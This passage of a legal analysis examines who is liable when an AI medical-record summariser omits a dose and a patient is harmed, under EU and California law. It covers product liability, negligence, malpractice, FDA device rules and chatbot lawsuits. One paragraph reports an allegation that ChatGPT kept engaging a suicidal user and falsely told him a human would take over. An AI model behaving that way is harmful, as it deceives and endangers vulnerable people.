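### Medical-device law

The company's tool may also be a medical device, depending largely on what the company says the tool is for. Medical devices that contain AI can fall under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which are its strictest. According to Mayer Brown, draft guidance from May 2026 bases a system's purpose on the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not exclude high-risk uses, the system counts as high-risk under the guidance.

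A company can't easily rely on a disclaimer in its terms if its sales brochure shows oncologists choosing doses from its summaries. The university has reason to name only research and teaching on its model card, because this makes clear that it did not offer the model for patient care.

The high-risk rules for AI in medical devices will not apply until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The patient receives the wrong dose in June 2027, so the company will not have broken those rules. But medical-device law already applies. If the company should have had its tool assessed as a device and failed to meet that law's safety requirements, the court could presume that the tool was defective.

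### Twenty-seven national laws

A directive binds governments, which have to write it into national law. Only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by August 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve countries had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands the furthest along, and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. In a country that misses the deadline, a patient generally can't sue a private company under the directive itself and has to use the existing national law.

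National laws will also differ where the directive lets them. Finland excludes the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany keeps it for most products. Finland and Sweden have drafted an easier test for patients who struggle to prove a defect, but Reed Smith doubts that the directive allows this. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) notes that courts will take some time to clarify the rules because these cover only new products.

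### The dispute over a separate AI liability law

In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive. The directive would have made it easier to sue people whose carelessness with AI caused harm, by giving claimants access to evidence and letting courts presume a causal link in some cases. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

Members of the European Parliament argued on 22 October 2026 about reviving the withdrawn AI liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba of the Socialists and Democrats called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and that people hold its manufacturer liable. She wants a law that also covers the development and testing of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish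 centre-right member, replied that Europe already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which are not yet in force.

According to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, also considers the AI Act sufficient to address the risks of autonomous AI agents. Jahangir's guest Risto Uuk, of the Future of Life Institute, names Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, among the members who see gaps in the law, so the dispute does not strictly follow party lines.

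The charger comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the new product liability directive already treats software like a charger when it injures someone. Van Sparrentak's point about testing is stronger, since a system that causes damage during testing may not yet be on the market. Kokalari has a reasonable case for seeing how the existing rules work before adding more. But the AI Act can only prevent injuries or punish companies, and its fines go to the authorities, so they don't compensate a patient whose kidneys were damaged.

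A new law would make the most difference in cases that the product liability directive leaves out. The patient who missed a scan because of bias but stayed healthy might have a claim, depending on what the law counted as harm. An injured patient might more easily prove that a hospital had used a tool carelessly. The university could also be liable if it had known about the old doses and said nothing. Supporters who want to protect free research would then have to decide whether academics who release models should also be exempt from claims based on carelessness.

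## Liability under United States law

If the dosing case happened in California, the patient would probably sue the doctor and the hospital first. The United States has no general counterpart to the European directive that makes software a product, so a claim against the company that sold the tool would start with a dispute over whether the tool is a product. The university would be even harder to hold liable. Most of the relevant law is state law, so the outcome could differ in other states.

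### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, an injured patient must prove that the defendant had a duty to take care, failed to do so and thereby caused the injury. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* quotes the state's rule that people are responsible for injuries caused by their lack of "ordinary care or skill". The rule applies whether or not the defendant charged money, so offering a model as a free download does not by itself rule out liability.

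Judge Learned Hand proposed a well-known test of carelessness in 1947. Skipping a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the chance of an accident without it and L the size of the loss. In the earlier example, testing changed doses would have cost the company $3,000 and the university $10,000. Suppose there was a 0.3% chance that skipping the test would lead to a $2 million injury. P × L is then $6,000, so the company was careless and the university was not. But if 20 companies build similar tools on the same weights, the university's omission puts $120,000 at risk, and its test looks cheap.

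The patient would also have to persuade a court that the university owed a duty to someone it had never dealt with. The university would reply that its model card named only research and teaching, and that the company, the hospital and the doctor each had a chance to catch the error. The university's disclaimer doesn't bind the patient, but it can still affect what the university should have expected. A court might also decide that the company's choice to sell the model for an untested clinical use was the real cause of the injury.

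### Malpractice and who pays now

Malpractice is negligence by a professional. Physicians are held to the standard of what a competent physician would do in the circumstances, and American courts usually leave that judgement to lay jurors who have heard experts hired by each side (Tacconelli, Merane et al., 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). Neither the university nor the company was treating the patient, so neither is an obvious defendant in a malpractice claim.

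In most states, healthcare providers are liable when something goes wrong with an AI tool they use, according to Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). Anderson describes a "standoff" between hospitals and the leading AI companies over who will be responsible for AI agents. Utah is considering shared liability. Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals there, has bought malpractice insurance. Anderson thinks this may be a sign that more technology companies will accept part of the risk.

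A model bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy group, would go further by letting states license companies to diagnose and prescribe through AI without a human supervising each case (Nonalgorithmic, *Who answers when the machine holds the license?*, 2026). A patient who relied on such a service would have a provider–patient relationship with the company, which is the usual basis for a malpractice claim. Earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026. The bill would hardly affect a university that posts model weights but doesn't treat patients.

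### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

Doctors may be worse off in court if they disagree with an AI system that turns out to be right. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports on a study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues that *NEJM AI* published in June 2025. More than 1,300 laypeople judged two invented lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed lung cancer, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about AI. These are the results for the brain bleed:

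| What participants learned | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | About 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and a stated share of its all-clear results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

The radiologist made the same mistake every time. In the lung cancer case, 78.7% of participants sided with the patient when AI had found the tumour. Participants were again more lenient towards the radiologist when told the AI's error rate. A releaser that publishes error rates therefore also gives doctors evidence they may need in court.

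In a follow-up with the same hypothetical case, described in Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, the team found that mock jurors were also less likely to fault a radiologist who read the scan twice. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% found fault when the radiologist read the scan only once, after AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it twice. Bernstein worries that doctors will protect themselves by ordering unnecessary scans.

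The doctor in the dosing case made the opposite mistake and followed the AI. Tacconelli and colleagues tested a situation closer to this one by repeating an experiment from *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021). In their scenario, a patient with ovarian cancer was harmed after a doctor consulted the hospital's AI system about a chemotherapy dose. The AI recommended either the standard dose or a different one, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The 1,202 American adults surveyed in 2023 rated, from 1 to 7, whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

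Doctors who accepted the AI's advice to give the standard dose scored 5.45 for reasonableness, and those who rejected it scored 4.74. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, the scores were about the same (5.16 for accepting and 5.03 for rejecting). German physicians, who often advise courts as experts, also rated accepting advice to give the standard dose as more reasonable than rejecting it.

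This helps the doctor a little, because 75 milligrams is an ordinary dose of docetaxel. But the experiment concerned advice about a dose, not a summary that omitted one from the record. The patient's expert would tell the jury that the standard dose had already harmed this patient and that the doctor had instructions to check. Real jurors also hear witnesses and deliberate, which may change their minds. Jurors may also blame the doctor more than the company. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who reported in 2025 that people consistently consider physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

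### Whether a language model is a product

Product liability covers manufacturing defects, defective designs and missing warnings, as Tech Policy Press' *From Dolls to Downloads* explains. Some of these claims are strict, meaning the injured person must prove a defect but not carelessness. American courts have traditionally limited such claims to tangible goods and things that closely resemble them.

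Courts have usually not applied product liability law to information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court ruled that the ideas in the book were not a product. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because pilots use charts as technical tools, like a compass.

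The best-known ruling on a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from May 2025. A mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had used the Character.AI app. The company argued that the app was a service, according to McWaters and Stubblefield (2026). The federal court in Florida let the product claims proceed, but only for alleged defects in the app's design, not in the ideas or expressions within it, as Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* explains. At that stage a court assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that the app was defective.

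In July 2025 the court refused to allow an early appeal, according to The National Law Review. By February 2026 the parties appeared close to a settlement (Calvert, 2026, *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*). A settlement would prevent a higher court from reviewing the ruling.

Other courts have since received many similar claims. On 3 February, an order in the California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, twelve of them according to The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The order did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April a federal judge let another suit against OpenAI continue despite a parallel case in state court. That dispute was not about whether ChatGPT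 is a product either.

The companies still dispute that product liability applies to chatbots. Google argued in May 2026 that a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuitable for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that in October OpenAI asked a Florida court to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting, arguing that ChatGPT can't be considered a product. A New Jersey bill would treat chatbots as products and make their providers strictly liable, according to EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*.

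A Florida pastor's suit against OpenAI, described in Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, is the case about a hosted model that most resembles a medical injury from a scientific model. The pastor alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs.

Plaintiffs can also avoid the product question by proving negligence. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*.

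### What would differ for downloaded weights

A court that follows *Garcia* would ask whether the injury came from a design or an expression. The company could compare its summary to the mushroom book. The patient could more convincingly compare it to the aeronautical chart, because the company sold the tool to report facts from a record and the tool omitted one. The argument is weaker against the university, which published a general tool for answering questions about cancer and did not design a summariser.

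Strict liability generally applies only to those in the business of selling or distributing products. A university that gives away a model as part of its research probably isn't in that business. Google's position is less clear, since businesses can be strictly liable for free samples.

Makers can also usually avoid strict liability for a defect that someone else introduced by substantially changing the product. OpenAI controls the whole of ChatGPT, so it rarely has this defence. The university could use the defence if the company's compression caused the error, and the version records described earlier would help show whether it did. The base-model developer resembles a supplier of parts, who is normally liable only if the part itself was defective or the supplier took a substantial role in building the final product. A general-purpose model that reads cancer records badly is not necessarily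 defective.

Some accusations against chatbot companies don't apply to a developer that only releases weights. According to McGuireWoods (2025), Zane Shamblin's parents allege in their suit that ChatGPT kept engaging with their suicidal son instead of refusing, and told him a human would take over, which never happened. A developer that only releases weights can't intervene in users' conversations, so a claim against it has to concern what it did before publication, such as how it trained and tested the model and what it warned about.

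### California's AB 316

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing that it caused the plaintiff's harm autonomously. The text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* leaves other defences intact, including those about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Labour unions supported the bill, and the technology association TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

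The law has no exception for open-source models and could apply to everyone in the dosing case, from the base-model developer to the doctor, but it does not make any of them liable. The company can't argue that the model dropped the dose by itself, but it can still blame the university's training or the doctor's failure to check. Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". It probably matters most for AI agents that act without a person approving each step.

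### Federal proposals and open-source developers

Two Senate bills from 2025 take different approaches to AI liability. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue under federal law. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from many claims when a professional such as a doctor uses their tool, provided the developers publish a model card and disclose known failures. In autumn 2026, senators from both parties were still pushing for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

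The RISE Act would suit a careful university, which could earn protection through honest documentation instead of insurance. But patients would depend even more on claims against doctors, which is the opposite of what the AMA wants. Without such a law, the main protection for free releases is the rule that limits strict liability to businesses, but that rule doesn't protect against negligence claims.

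Federal politicians have also tried to override state AI laws. A 2025 budget bill included a ban on enforcing many of them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself. A measure aimed at AI-specific laws would threaten AB 316 more than it would threaten ordinary negligence law, which applies to far more than AI.

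### Consumer protection and discrimination

Consumer protection laws forbid businesses from misleading people or treating them unfairly, and state attorneys general can enforce these laws even if no patient has been injured. Texas sued OpenAI under such laws in October 2026, alleging that the company's chatbot often gives harmful advice (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight other states filed coordinated suits against the company that month.

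An unfair competition claim against the releaser of a free model with an accurate disclaimer would be weak, because the releaser sold nothing and may have misled nobody. Boasts like those at Galactica's launch would make the claim stronger. Even then, California's unfair competition law lets private claimants recover money they lost to the business but not damages for an injury, so it would do little for the patient in the dosing case.

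Federal law also bars health programmes that receive federal money from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. A 2024 rule under this law required them to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce such discrimination in the decision tools they use. This duty falls mainly on hospitals, not on whoever posted the weights. The law doesn't list income, so a hospital using a tool that recommends fewer scans for poor patients might not break the rule.

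The healthcare law prohibits discrimination by race, but a patient may still have trouble suing over a biased model. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private claimants under a related civil rights law must prove intentional discrimination, and a bias that a model learned from its data is little evidence that anyone intended to discriminate. Courts disagree about whether the healthcare law allows broader claims.

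### When the FDA treats software as a medical device

A medical device may need review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January to replace a version from earlier that month, explains when software for health professionals escapes this. The software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals from tests and sensors.
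2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or guidelines.
3. It supports a professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The company's tool probably meets the first three conditions. The FDA lists patient data summaries, such as discharge papers, among its examples of software that can qualify. The fourth condition is harder to meet because the agency wants recommendations to be based on inputs that omit nothing important. It also excludes software for urgent decisions, since professionals are unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. A routine chemotherapy appointment isn't an emergency, but a doctor in a full clinic may have just as little time. A tool that displayed every dose with its date and linked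 to the record would have a better case for exemption.

The same model could be a device if the company offered it to patients as an app that recommends treatment, because the exemption for professionals' software would not apply. Under the January guidance, the FDA no longer intends to enforce its requirements against software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency otherwise kept its approach.

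The guidance doesn't specify who counts as the manufacturer when a hospital adapts an open model. FDA regulations define a manufacturer as anyone who designs, makes, assembles or processes a finished device. A hospital that fine-tunes weights into a diagnostic tool could fit that definition, while a university that offers them only for research has a good argument that it made no finished device. The FDA is more lenient with doctors who alter software solely for their own practice. It is unclear how far this leniency would protect a large hospital system, and it wouldn't protect one that sold the tool to others.

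Makers of products that escape FDA review can still be sued. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that federal law overrides many state claims over devices that have passed the FDA's strictest kind of review. Most AI devices reach the market through easier routes, which give their makers much less protection.

### The dosing case in California

The patient has a strong malpractice claim against the doctor, who prescribed without opening the record. The hospital may be negligent too, because it told doctors to check every summary but gave them no time to do so. The hospital's lawyers could cite this instruction as evidence of care, but the patient's lawyers could use the clinic's schedule to show that nobody expected doctors to check the summaries.

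The negligence claim against the company is good, but the strict liability claim is uncertain. The company sold the tool for reading cancer records without running the inexpensive test that checks whether it changes doses. It would probably cite the Alabama heart-screening case, where a licence leaving final decisions to doctors protected the developer, according to Bettelheim. A California court doesn't have to follow that ruling, and here the tool misreported a fact that the doctor needed to make the final decision.

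The patient would probably lose against the university unless the university's emails or test results showed that it knew about the old doses before publication. Concealing a known danger is much harder to defend than failing to look for one, and the free licence would be a weak excuse for it. Without similar evidence, the base-model developer is an even less likely defendant.

Suppose the patient wins $1.5 million for medical costs and lost income and $500,000 for pain and suffering. A jury assigns 55% of the fault to the company, 25% to the doctor and 20% to the hospital. In California, each negligent defendant can be liable for all of the financial loss but only for its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. If the company is bankrupt, the patient can still collect the full $1.5 million from the hospital or the doctor, but only 45% of the other $500,000, or $225,000. The patient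 therefore loses $275,000 of the company's $1.1 million share, and the hospital and the doctor cover the remaining $825,000.
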